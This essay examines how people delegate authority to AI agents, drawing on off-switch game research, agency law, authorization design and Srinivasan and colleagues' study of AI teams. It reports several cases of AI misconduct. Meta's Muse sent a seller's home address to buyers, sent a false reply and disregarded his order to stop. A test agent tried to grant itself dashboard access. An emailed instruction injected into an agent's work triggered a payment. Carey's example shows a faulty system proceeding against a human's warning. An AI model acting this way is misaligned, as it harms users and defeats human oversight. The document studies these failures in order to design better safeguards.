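Reviews give the principal some evidence of her own. In *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu, 2026), the agent knows how good its project is and always wants more money, while the principal wants to match the funding to the project's quality. She funds the project for two periods, with a public review in between that is more likely to go well if the project is better.

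In one of Liu's examples, every quality from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the chance of a good review is the same as the quality, so a project of quality 90 has a 90% chance. The best funding rule gives these amounts:

| Quality the agent reports | First period | Second period after a good review | Second period after a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 58 | 62 | 22 |
| 10 | 42 | 78 | 38 |

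An agent that claims high quality gets more money at first but less later, whether the review is good or bad. Without this penalty, every agent would claim 90. With it, an agent whose project's true quality is 90 expects 116 in total whatever it reports, and one whose project's true quality is 10 expects 84, so neither has a reason to lie. Liu shows more generally that a good review raises funding and a bad one cuts it, and that the best projects get the least funding after a bad review.

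The principal also does better in the first period than in the second, even though she knows more after the review. The prospect of the review lets her get useful information from the agent beforehand, but she then has to follow through with larger rewards and cuts than she would otherwise choose. A clinic manager could set spending limits in a similar way, giving a higher initial limit to an agent that claims to need one and cutting it sharply if a review in June goes badly.

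These rules work only if the agent wants more money or freedom later, which a software agent may not. But its designers can sometimes set its rewards directly, which an employer can't do with a person's preferences. Bergemann and colleagues show how a designer could link two AI agents' rewards, so that what one gains from an action depends on what the other does. If the designer knows enough about how the agents' biases are related, this competition can reveal the biases and bring both agents' actions close to what the designer wants.

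## When should the agent come back and ask?

Ceilings and budgets apply before the agent decides, and reviews come afterwards. In between, the agent can ask the manager what she wants. Asking about every order would hand much of the work back to her, but if the agent never asks, it will eventually buy something she would have refused.

### Why an agent would want to ask

*Deferring* means leaving a choice to the principal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent gains by deferring, using the example of a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

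The purchasing agent has much the same options: it can buy, drop the idea, or propose the purchase and wait. Let $U$ be what the purchase is worth to the manager, which she knows and the agent doesn't. If the agent decides alone, it buys whenever the average value is positive. If it asks, and she always answers correctly, the purchase goes ahead only when $U$ is positive. The gain from asking is therefore

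$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\;\ge\;0$$

The gain from asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent is unsure whether the purchase is good. If she says yes, the agent makes a good purchase, and if she says no, it avoids a bad one. This holds even when the agent is almost certain that she will say yes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

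The argument holds only if the manager's answer depends on what the purchase is worth. If she answered by tossing a coin, the agent would do at least as well by choosing for itself. The agent must also want what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, needn't have interests of its own. But the agent with a bias of 10 boxes knows that she would cut its order, so it has a reason not to ask, and she would have to require it to ask.

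### A manager who sometimes gets it wrong

Principals make mistakes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler has poor judgement, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Suppose a purchase is worth $10 to the clinic with probability $p$ and loses it $10 otherwise. Buying without asking is worth

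$$10p-10(1-p)=10(2p-1)$$

If the agent asks, and the manager gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, she approves a good purchase with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$. Asking is then worth

$$10p(1-e)-10(1-p)e=10(p-e)$$

So asking is better when $e$ is below $1-p$, ignoring the cost of the question. If the agent is 60% sure that the purchase is good, the manager can be wrong up to 40% of the time and still be worth asking. If it is 95% sure, she can be wrong only 5% of the time. (When $p$ is below one half, the agent's alternative is not to buy, and asking is better if $e$ is below $p$.)

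The threshold $1-p$ is also the error rate of a manager who approves every proposal. When $p$ is 95%, she could be right 95% of the time without reading any of them. Her answers improve on the agent's own decisions only if she is right more often than that.

The threshold rises when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. If a contract would gain the clinic $10 with probability 95% and lose it $100 otherwise, asking is worthwhile as long as the manager errs less than about 34% of the time. The agent is as confident as before, but avoiding one bad contract now saves as much as the clinic would forgo if the manager wrongly turned down ten good ones.

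She may also be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who mostly errs over unimportant things. With one setting of their formula, someone who chooses wrongly 45% of the time when $1 is at stake does so only 12% of the time when $10 is. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the purchase's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from asking is then

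$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that she approves a purchase worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules what the agent would have done. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her answers follow the purchase's value. The second is what the agent would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

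A designer could make an agent ask more by making it less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident agent is ineffective, while an overconfident one is hard to correct. They also found that being less sure reduces an agent's effectiveness more when it has more options to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is somewhat uncertain about what she wants.

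### The cost of a hundred questions

Suppose each question costs $1 of the manager's time and she answers wrongly 2% of the time. Of the year's 100 orders, 80 are routine, and each of these has a 95% chance of being good. The other 20 are doubtful, and each has a 60% chance. An order is worth $10 if it is good and loses $10 if it is bad.

| When the agent asks | Questions | Expected value of the orders | Value after the cost of asking |
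|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $760 | $760 |
| About every order | 100 | $860 | $760 |
| About the 20 doubtful orders | 20 | $836 | $816 |
| Once, about all 20 doubtful orders together | 1 | $836 | $835 |

With these numbers, asking about every order is worth the same as never asking. Before subtracting the cost of the question, asking is worth $3.80 for each doubtful order and 30 cents for each routine one.

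The second row probably overstates the value of asking about every order, because a manager who gets two questions a week about gloves may stop thinking about her answers. If her error rate rises to 10%, that value falls to $680, and asking about the routine orders would lose money even if the questions themselves cost nothing.

Delay also reduces the value of asking. If there is a one in ten chance that a bargain will be gone before she replies, asking about a doubtful order is still worthwhile, since it brings in $5.22 instead of $2. But asking about a routine order brings in $8.37, less than the $9 from buying at once.

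The last row of the table looks best because one answer settles many orders. Asking once works if all 20 orders raise the same doubt, such as whether the nurses will accept Brand B. If some involve a new brand and others a new supplier, the agent learns much less from a yes to "may I try something different?" than it might assume. A wrong answer would also affect all 20 orders.

### When each side knows something different

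The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that always asking may no longer be best, even with a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

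| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because she would lose 1 on average by running unknown code, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because she would gain 2. The average result is 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code is worth 1 on average, and new code is worth 2.5 because it now runs only on computers that can handle it, so the overall average rises to 1.75.

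Selective asking works better here partly because the user knows that the assistant asks only when it has new code, so she can take that into account when she answers. If the assistant asked every time, she couldn't tell from the question whether it had new code.

Garber and colleagues also show that one side can decide alone if it knows everything the other knows, or if the other can pass on everything it has seen. A purchasing agent that asks "may I buy from the rival?" should therefore include the price, the delivery record and the reason for its doubt, so that the manager doesn't have to guess. Partial improvements in information or communication don't always lead the AI to defer more. In some of their games, the best strategy has the AI defer less after the human learns more, or after the two gain a limited way to communicate.

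Their model still assumes that asking is free and happens only once. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines both assumptions, along with the assumption that the human is rational. An agent that expects to keep working loses more if it is switched off, because it also loses the chance to learn and act later. This matters less for a purchasing agent, because a refusal normally cancels one order and leaves the agent running.

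### When the agent thinks it knows better

Asking is pointless if the agent ignores the answer, but an agent that has learned a lot about its principal may sometimes have good reason to ignore it. If the manager has ordered 40 boxes every fortnight for a year and one day types 4,000, a good agent wouldn't simply place the order.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know what the human wants, but it learns from her orders. If she never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes does, a robot that works out what she wants can do better than one that follows each order literally, but only by occasionally disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain this way, although her mistakes also slow its learning.

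These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. When Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about, it disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. When the model instead included things the human didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

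This could happen at the clinic if the agent considers price and delivery time but not comfort. If the manager keeps choosing the more expensive of two gloves because nurses can't work in the other, her choices will look like mistakes to the agent. It may then overrule her about comfort, which she understands better than it does.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first ten orders and check whether its model can explain them. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when the model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when it was complete. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

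The check may not catch every error, and the asking rule has a similar weakness because the agent supplies the probability $p$. Suppose an order has a 60% chance of being good, but the agent believes the chance is 99%. If the manager errs 2% of the time, the agent doesn't ask under the rule. The clinic then makes $2 on average from the order, when asking would have brought in $5.80 before the cost of the question.

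*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can lead an AI system to go ahead despite a human's warning. In its example, the system has a 10% chance of containing an error that turns a minus sign into a plus. One option gives the human either 2 or −50, with equal chances, and she knows which. Another gives her 1 for certain. A faulty system counts the −50 as +54, so it takes her warning against the first option to mean only that the option is worth 54 rather than 2, and it goes ahead. This happens in 5% of cases and produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other 95% can't make up for that loss because no outcome is worth more than 2.

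If the designers instead make the system always shut down when she tells it to, she can order the safe option and stop the system if it disobeys. That earns 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the system can avoid the situation in which she could stop it. Carey argues more generally that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the system having correct beliefs about what people want.

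A requirement to ask can also be enforced from outside the agent. If the clinic's payment card needs the manager's approval for anything over $1,000, even an overconfident agent has to ask about a large order. It could still split the order into smaller ones, so the bank should apply the limit to the total spent with each supplier.

### Approving without knowing

Requiring the agent to ask gives the manager the right to decide, which Aghion and Tirole call *formal authority*. It doesn't necessarily give her actual control, or *real authority*, which depends on who has the information.

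Suppose the manager must approve all 100 orders. She reads one proposal in ten carefully enough to spot any bad order, and approves the rest unread. She has formal authority over every order but real authority over only about ten. If 95% of the agent's proposals are good, her review will change an order about once every two years. Otherwise, the clinic will buy what the agent proposed, just as it would if the agent never asked.

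The manager may have a good reason not to read routine proposals carefully. Careful reading prevents a $10 loss one time in 20, so it saves 50 cents on average but costs $1 of her time. The better the agent gets, the less reason she has to read what it sends her. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval to catch rare but serious mistakes, because people learn to stop looking after a long run of good proposals. The manager may also be blamed for a bad order, since the record shows she approved it.

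Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that affect a subordinate's real authority. An agent that sends 50 requests on a Friday afternoon, each marked urgent, will probably get most of them approved, whether or not anyone designed it to. A manager who received five requests a month and had time to look into them could keep more real authority.

But in Aghion and Tirole's theory, giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative, so taking that authority back reduces it. An employee who expects the manager to scrutinise every proposal may stop looking for better suppliers. A software agent won't be discouraged in this way unless its training or instructions make it avoid refusals, but it may still learn to propose only what the manager usually accepts.

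### How people grant permission

Many people seem to approve an AI agent's requests for permission too readily. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes an experiment in which a simulated assistant asked participants for access to personal data while it did tasks such as booking travel. Their options included sharing an item automatically from then on and refusing ever to share it.

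About 95% of participants chose automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared information that the task didn't need in at least some scenarios. When the assistant asked for data unrelated to the task, the proportion choosing "share always" fell from roughly 83% to 74%. So people noticed that something was wrong, but most still gave permanent permission.

Participants were more cautious about finance tasks, where 22% chose automatic sharing, than about entertainment tasks, where about 56% did. They withheld their US Social Security numbers almost half the time, including in tasks that required them. Withholding required information is the opposite mistake to oversharing, and it suggests that people were reacting more to how sensitive the data sounded than to what the task needed. The assistant was simulated and nothing real depended on the answers, so people might be more careful with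 their own accounts, or less careful when they are in a hurry.

The researchers also built a system that predicts what a user would say from that user's earlier answers and those of similar users. It was correct on about 85% of more than 7,000 test decisions, and on more than 94% of those where it was confident. An agent could use such predictions to decide when to ask. But users may approve things that aren't good for them. If they routinely share data that a task doesn't need, an agent that relies on accurate predictions of their choices will share it too.

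### One "always" and a stranger at the door

In September 2026, a Toronto technology reviewer named Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. He gave it his address as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to message buyers, he could grant it once or permanently, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. He chose "Allow Always".

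Muse then agreed to sell a keyboard and sent the buyer Robb's address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* recounts from Robb's screenshots that the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name. Robb learned of the sale only late that night.

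Reports of the price differ. Mint says Muse accepted $600, but NDTV Profit says the keyboard was listed at 15 Canadian dollars, and Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* gives the agreed price as $10. The lower figures fit Robb's complaint that Muse accepted a lowball offer.

Robb had expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he reviewed the records with Meta and learned that his permanent permission covered a reply template that included his address. Meta found "no breach of privacy controls", though Robb says the company plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

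Both sides can be right. Robb did allow Muse to send messages without asking, but he didn't specify what Muse could use them to do. Muse accepted an offer in one message, gave a stranger Robb's address in another, and said something false in a third. Similarly, the photographer's permission to bank cheques didn't let her business manager give up the legal claims mentioned on the back of one.

Permanent permission requires the least asking, since one question covers every later message. But Robb had to answer that question when he knew least about what those messages would say. This hardly matters for replies such as "still available", because a mistake does little harm and the right answer rarely changes. Arranging the pickup, however, required knowing whether Robb would be at home that evening. Muse couldn't learn that from permission he had given in advance, but he could have told it in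 seconds.

When Robb asked for an explanation, Muse said that he had entered the address and separately approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly taken the two together as permission to send the address to buyers. "I never asked for consent," it wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). An AI system's account of why it did something is weak evidence of the real cause, and the template may be a better explanation. Still, people as well as software can easily make the mistake of combining two narrow permissions into a broader one.

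Muse also failed in two ways that had nothing to do with how Robb worded his consent. When selling another item, it suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Robb also told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test it. Muse gave the address to five more people, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Cypriot article based on The Guardian's reporting. Asking Robb more questions wouldn't have prevented either failure, because he had already given the answer.

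When Muse launched, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised that it would check with users before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Neither example matched Robb's case, because he was selling and the messages went through Marketplace. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), published in November, says that purchases need approval every time, while for other tasks users can choose whether Muse must ask each time and how long their permission lasts. It also says that "Each yes covers only what you approved", but Robb and Muse interpreted his approval differently. A prompt with separate permissions for answering questions, accepting offers, sharing the address and arranging visits would have taken him perhaps a minute longer to fill in.

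## How long does the authority last, and can the agent pass it on?

Robb's "Allow Always" had no end date, and neither does the instruction the clinic manager gave in January to keep the cupboard stocked. By September, the agent may still have permission to buy gloves, or that permission may have lapsed without anyone saying so.

### How authority ends

Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's text, the manager can withdraw the agent's authority even if she had agreed not to, though she may be liable for breaking that agreement. The withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it, so an order the agent placed an hour before her email arrived is still authorised.

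Authority also ends when the job is done. Chest of Books' *Sec. 91. By Terms Of Original Agreement*, from an older textbook, gives the example of an agent whose authority to sell a piece of real estate ends once it is sold. Authority under "Order 40 boxes today" likewise ends once the order is placed, but authority under "Keep the cupboard stocked" continues after each order because the cupboard will need restocking.

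Courts have traditionally treated authority with no fixed term as lasting for a reasonable time. The Institute's sections on termination don't list this as a separate ground, but section 3.09 can have the same effect. It ends authority when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". Those circumstances could be years of silence or a single event. Because the test is what the agent *should* conclude, an agent can't keep its authority by not reading its messages.

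An agency can also end because both sides abandon it, and USLegal explains that courts look for evidence of this in their conduct. If the agent orders nothing for a year and the manager starts buying gloves herself, a court might well find that they had both abandoned the agency.

None of this automatically protects the clinic against its suppliers. Under section 3.11, apparent authority continues until a supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. A manager who withdraws the agent's permission should therefore tell the suppliers too.

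### Authority that outlasts the principal's ability to supervise

A power of attorney is a document that authorises one person to act for another, often over money or property. *District of Columbia § 21-2601.10* (D.C. Code, 2026) ends an ordinary power of attorney when the principal becomes incapacitated, while a *durable* one continues. Under the same section, the agent's authority also lasts "notwithstanding a lapse of time" unless the document provides otherwise, so the rule about a reasonable time doesn't apply.

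It makes sense that a durable power doesn't expire with time, because someone may sign one at 50 and need it at 80, when she can no longer renew it or appoint another agent. The drawback is that she may also be unable to notice misconduct or revoke the power. The clinic manager's instruction has much less need to be durable, because the agent can ask her any week whether she still wants what she wanted in January.

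### A glove order for half a clinic

Suppose the clinic closes one of its two floors in June and its patient numbers halve. The agent's authority to place a July order at the old rate depends on what it knew or should have worked out. If the manager copied it into the announcement, or boxes are plainly piling up, it should conclude that she no longer wants that many gloves. It presumably keeps its authority to buy some, since the remaining floor still needs them. If nobody told it and the stock figures looked normal, the July order is authorised and the clinic has to pay.

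The wording of the instruction affects how quickly it goes out of date. Suppose the clinic used 80 boxes of gloves a week before June and uses 40 afterwards. An agent told to order 40 boxes whenever stock falls below 40 will order half as often. An agent told to order 40 boxes every Monday and Thursday will buy 40 more a week than the clinic uses, leaving about 1,000 spare boxes after six months. But even the first instruction can become outdated. If the remaining floor treats patients with latex allergies, the agent may order the right number of boxes but still buy latex gloves.

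### Should instructions expire automatically?

If the manager doesn't want to rely on the agent to notice such changes, she can give the instruction an expiry date. Frequent renewals take up her time, while infrequent ones let an outdated instruction run for longer. Suppose each renewal costs $c$, there is a small chance $\lambda$ each month of a change that the agent misses, and an outdated instruction then costs the clinic $h$ a month until the next renewal. If the instruction lasts $T$ months, a change comes on average about halfway through, so the total cost per month is roughly

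$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

Suppose a renewal takes $20 of her time, the monthly chance of a change is 2%, and an outdated instruction costs $200 a month. She should then renew about every three months, at a total cost of about $13 a month. Renewing every week would cost about $87 a month, and renewing once a year about $26. If an outdated instruction cost four times as much, she should renew twice as often.

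The formula leaves out what happens if she forgets to renew, which could leave her with an empty cupboard. It also assumes that she thinks about each renewal. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn that too many requests for fresh approval cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad permissions that the system remembers, while too few leave agents acting on outdated authority. They add that a token, the digital pass that lets software use a service, can stay valid after the task is finished or expire in the middle of it.

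Checking again when something relevant changes avoids some of these problems. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala imagines an employee, Emily, who asks an AI assistant to get her access to a client's dashboard. The assistant may submit only one request. Before she gets access, the system checks that she is still eligible, and it pauses if she has moved off that client's account. The clinic could similarly require the agent to check with the manager whenever patient numbers rise or fall by more than a fifth, and otherwise renew the instruction once a year. These checks catch only changes that somebody thought to list, so the yearly renewal is still useful.

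### May a delegate delegate?

Purchase (e), in which the agent hands price negotiation to another agent, conflicts with the old legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"). The main reason for the maxim is that the principal chose this agent, perhaps for its skill or honesty, and her trust doesn't extend to whomever it picks. The maxim matters most when the law entrusts a decision to particular people. In the 1950s case *Vine v National Dock Labour Board*, the House of Lords held that a board with statutory power to discipline dock workers couldn't pass that power to a committee.

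No large organisation could follow a strict version of the maxim. As an Australian judge observed, nobody expects the head of a government department to perform personally every duty carried out in their name. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code therefore lets an agent delegate its powers in four cases, unless the principal has forbidden it:

- The act is purely mechanical.
- The agent can't lawfully do it, but the sub-agent can.
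- Delegating such powers is the usage of the place.
- The principal has specially authorised it.

The American Law Institute's section 3.15 has no such list. It lets an agent appoint a *subagent* if the agent has actual or apparent authority to do so, so the test for implied authority applies here too.

The purchasing agent could probably delegate the collection of price quotes, which is close to mechanical. Negotiating requires judgment about what to concede in return for a lower price, and the agent can lawfully do it itself, so it may delegate negotiation only if established usage or the manager permits it. Software agents now routinely split work among themselves, and if the manager picked a product that she knew worked this way, she has arguably accepted it.

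Bringing in another company's negotiator is harder to justify. Under section 2368 of the California Civil Code, a factor (a merchant who sells goods on behalf of the owner) may delegate to a partner or servant, but not to anyone "in an independent employment". That rule doesn't cover a purchasing agent, but a similar concern applies. An outside negotiator works for a business that the manager hasn't chosen and may not know.

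An agent also can't settle the question by deciding that its authority is broad enough. Under section 2322 of the California Civil Code, authority given in general terms, however broad, doesn't let the agent define the scope of the agency.

If the purchasing agent had authority to appoint the negotiator, the negotiator acts for the clinic, and under section 3.15 the purchasing agent answers to the manager for what the negotiator does. If it had no such authority, the purchasing agent becomes the negotiator's principal and the manager, in the words of section 2350 of the California Civil Code (2005), "has no connection" with the negotiator. The negotiator then couldn't normally commit the clinic to a price, unless the manager had led the supplier to believe that it could.

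### Building the limits into software

Computer scientists are trying to enforce such limits through the systems that agents use, instead of relying on each agent to interpret its authority correctly. Their main tool is *attenuation*, which lets authority narrow but not widen as it passes from one agent to the next. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) describe several ways to limit a delegation. It can cover only certain resources or actions, apply only under some condition (such as being on the company's network), expire at a set time, or require several people's approval.

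A delegation can also have a maximum depth. A depth of zero forbids the agent from passing it on, and a depth of one allows one hand-off. Catholic canon law similarly bars anyone from passing on a sub-delegated power unless the person who delegated it expressly allowed this.

For each resource $o$, Ibrahim and Li's system works out which agents may use it:

$$\text{Allowed}(o)=\text{InScope}(o)\cap\text{Delegated}(o)$$

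An agent is in scope for a resource if it has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. It is delegated if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may use the resource. In the paper's example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour. During that hour, the agent can open a folder that Bob is allowed to view, as long as its session is in the right scope. When the hour ends, the agent loses access.

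Because the system checks the whole chain at each request, withdrawing Bob's delegation also cuts off any agent further down the chain that depended on it. The withdrawal can take effect before those agents know about it, whereas in agency law the withdrawal of authority takes effect only with notice.

The same structure provides a record of why an agent could use a resource and on whose behalf. Without that record, people may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Vuppala describes a test in which an agent was told that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, so it tried to grant access directly instead of filing a request. If such an agent borrows an administrator's account, the log shows only that account, not who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it. Vuppala recommends giving the agent its own identity and keeping a log that it can't edit.

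### Why narrower access can still defeat the purpose

Attenuation would prevent some serious failures. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a finance sub-agent without the "read only" limit, and the payment goes through because the sub-agent has a valid credential. If the agent had passed on the limit too, the payment system could have refused the payment.

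Ibrahim and Li concentrate on limiting resources because it is much harder to list every action an agent may take. But a chain can go wrong even if every agent has less access than the one before:

1. The manager tells the purchasing agent to keep the cupboard stocked at the lowest cost. She lets it read the stock records and make deals with five suppliers.
2. The purchasing agent tells a negotiator to get Brand A below $7 a box. It lets the negotiator deal with only one of those suppliers and read no records.

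The negotiator gets a price of $6.80 by agreeing to delivery within 60 days instead of two, although the cupboard will be empty by next week. It has done exactly what the purchasing agent asked, using less access than the purchasing agent had.

Attenuation guarantees that the negotiator can use only what the purchasing agent can use. It doesn't guarantee that the negotiator will use it in a way that serves the manager's objective. Permission to deal with a supplier allows both good and terrible deals, and the negotiator never received the part of the instruction that distinguished them ("keep the cupboard stocked").

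Surapani and colleagues likewise argue that, in general, a permission such as "read files" doesn't record what the task is for, who may receive the results or when the task is over, and that agents often shorten or drop this context when they pass work on. Some researchers propose attaching a description of the task to the permission, but nobody has settled how to make that description precise enough for a machine to enforce and simple enough for a user to understand. A simpler partial remedy is to send the original instruction with each subtask, so that the negotiator would at least have known that the clinic couldn't wait 60 days for gloves.

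### Who answers for the chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, sets out how authority, responsibility and accountability could work along a chain of delegation. Roughly, responsibility is the duty to see that the task is done properly, and accountability is the duty to answer for the result.

In this framework, each agent passes on only the authority that a subtask needs, and the system can withdraw that authority if the sub-agent behaves suspiciously. The agent that delegates the work remains responsible for checking it. The purchasing agent would verify the negotiator's deal and send the manager a signed record, which she would check instead of auditing the negotiator herself.

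Even as authority shrinks, an agent remains accountable for the whole task it accepted and can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. In Norman and Reed's logic, a principal likewise stays responsible for what she delegates. If the negotiator's deal costs the clinic money, the clinic holds the purchasing agent liable, and the purchasing agent then seeks compensation from the negotiator under their own agreement.

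In a long chain, the user can't realistically inspect the fifth sub-agent. Tomašev and his co-authors therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. The purchasing agent would have to guarantee the negotiator's deal or go back to the manager. They also warn against putting a person in the chain just to take the blame for decisions that person can't really control.

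The paper doesn't test these design proposals. A guarantee from software is worth only as much as the company or deposit behind it, and the framework's proposals include requiring agents to put up money in advance. Even with a guarantee, the manager may prefer to have the gloves rather than a claim for damages.

### When every agent does only its own part

The paper also warns of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which responsibility is spread so widely that nobody clearly has it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem, in which agents that would fix a harm when working alone fail to fix it in a team. They gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine running on the same model, with one project manager dividing the work among eight coders. The experiments used five Anthropic models, which newer ones have since replaced.

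One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Everyone else cost $500, which brought the average to at least $1,445 a patient. The program couldn't meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

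With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models.

A second job was to build a news recommender that kept misinformation out of its top 50 articles while attracting as many views as possible. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a small gap on one task doesn't show that a model will work safely in teams on another. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten scenarios, some ethically dubious. Teams clearly did worse on ethics with the oldest model, Opus 4.1, but the gaps were smaller with the others.

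Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changes to the team. The table shows how much some of these changes raised the safety score compared with the ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program (points) | News recommender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
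| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. The project manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it set out safety requirements for the whole program. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although it closed only part of the gap on the recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, perhaps because each could still leave the problem to the other seven.

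In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of the missed cases. When they did find missed cases, they were less likely to try to fix the program. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but only 16% in the recommender task, where the result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the advantage.

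The study covers only Anthropic's models and tasks with conflicting goals. A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treats every patient for sepsis would catch every case but also treat patients who don't have it. The researchers used the single agent as their standard because it shows how the same model balances the goals when given the whole task, but a hospital might want a different balance.

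Even so, the results are in tension with attenuation. A coder that ignores a fault outside its module is staying within its assigned task, as a security engineer would normally want. The safety lead could fix such faults because it had unusually broad authority, which would also make it more dangerous if it were mistaken or hijacked. A milder version of the safety lead's role may be enough in the glove chain. The negotiator could have narrow access and no power to accept a deal, while the purchasing agent stays responsible for keeping the cupboard full and checks the delivery date before it agrees to $6.80.

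## What do AI developers tell their systems an instruction covers?

When the clinic manager tells an AI agent to keep the cupboard stocked, somebody has already told it how to read her. The company that built the underlying model trained it to treat requests in a certain way, and some of these companies publish the rules they train towards. If she never mentions contracts, what the agent does about them depends largely on those rules. (They describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match its own.)

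### A scope agreed in advance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) ranks instructions by authority. *Root* rules rank highest, and nobody who uses the model can override them. Rules that OpenAI sets for particular products come next, followed by instructions from developers who build applications, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them.

Under one root rule, the assistant should consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. But it must never pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest how to approach the colleague, but it may not message the colleague on its own initiative.

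Read strictly, "logically dictated" is narrower than implied authority in agency law, which also covers incidental means. A request for gloves doesn't logically dictate any particular supplier. OpenAI deals with this by requiring the assistant and the user to share a *scope of autonomy*, which settles three things:

- which sub-goals the assistant may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used
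- when the assistant must stop and ask

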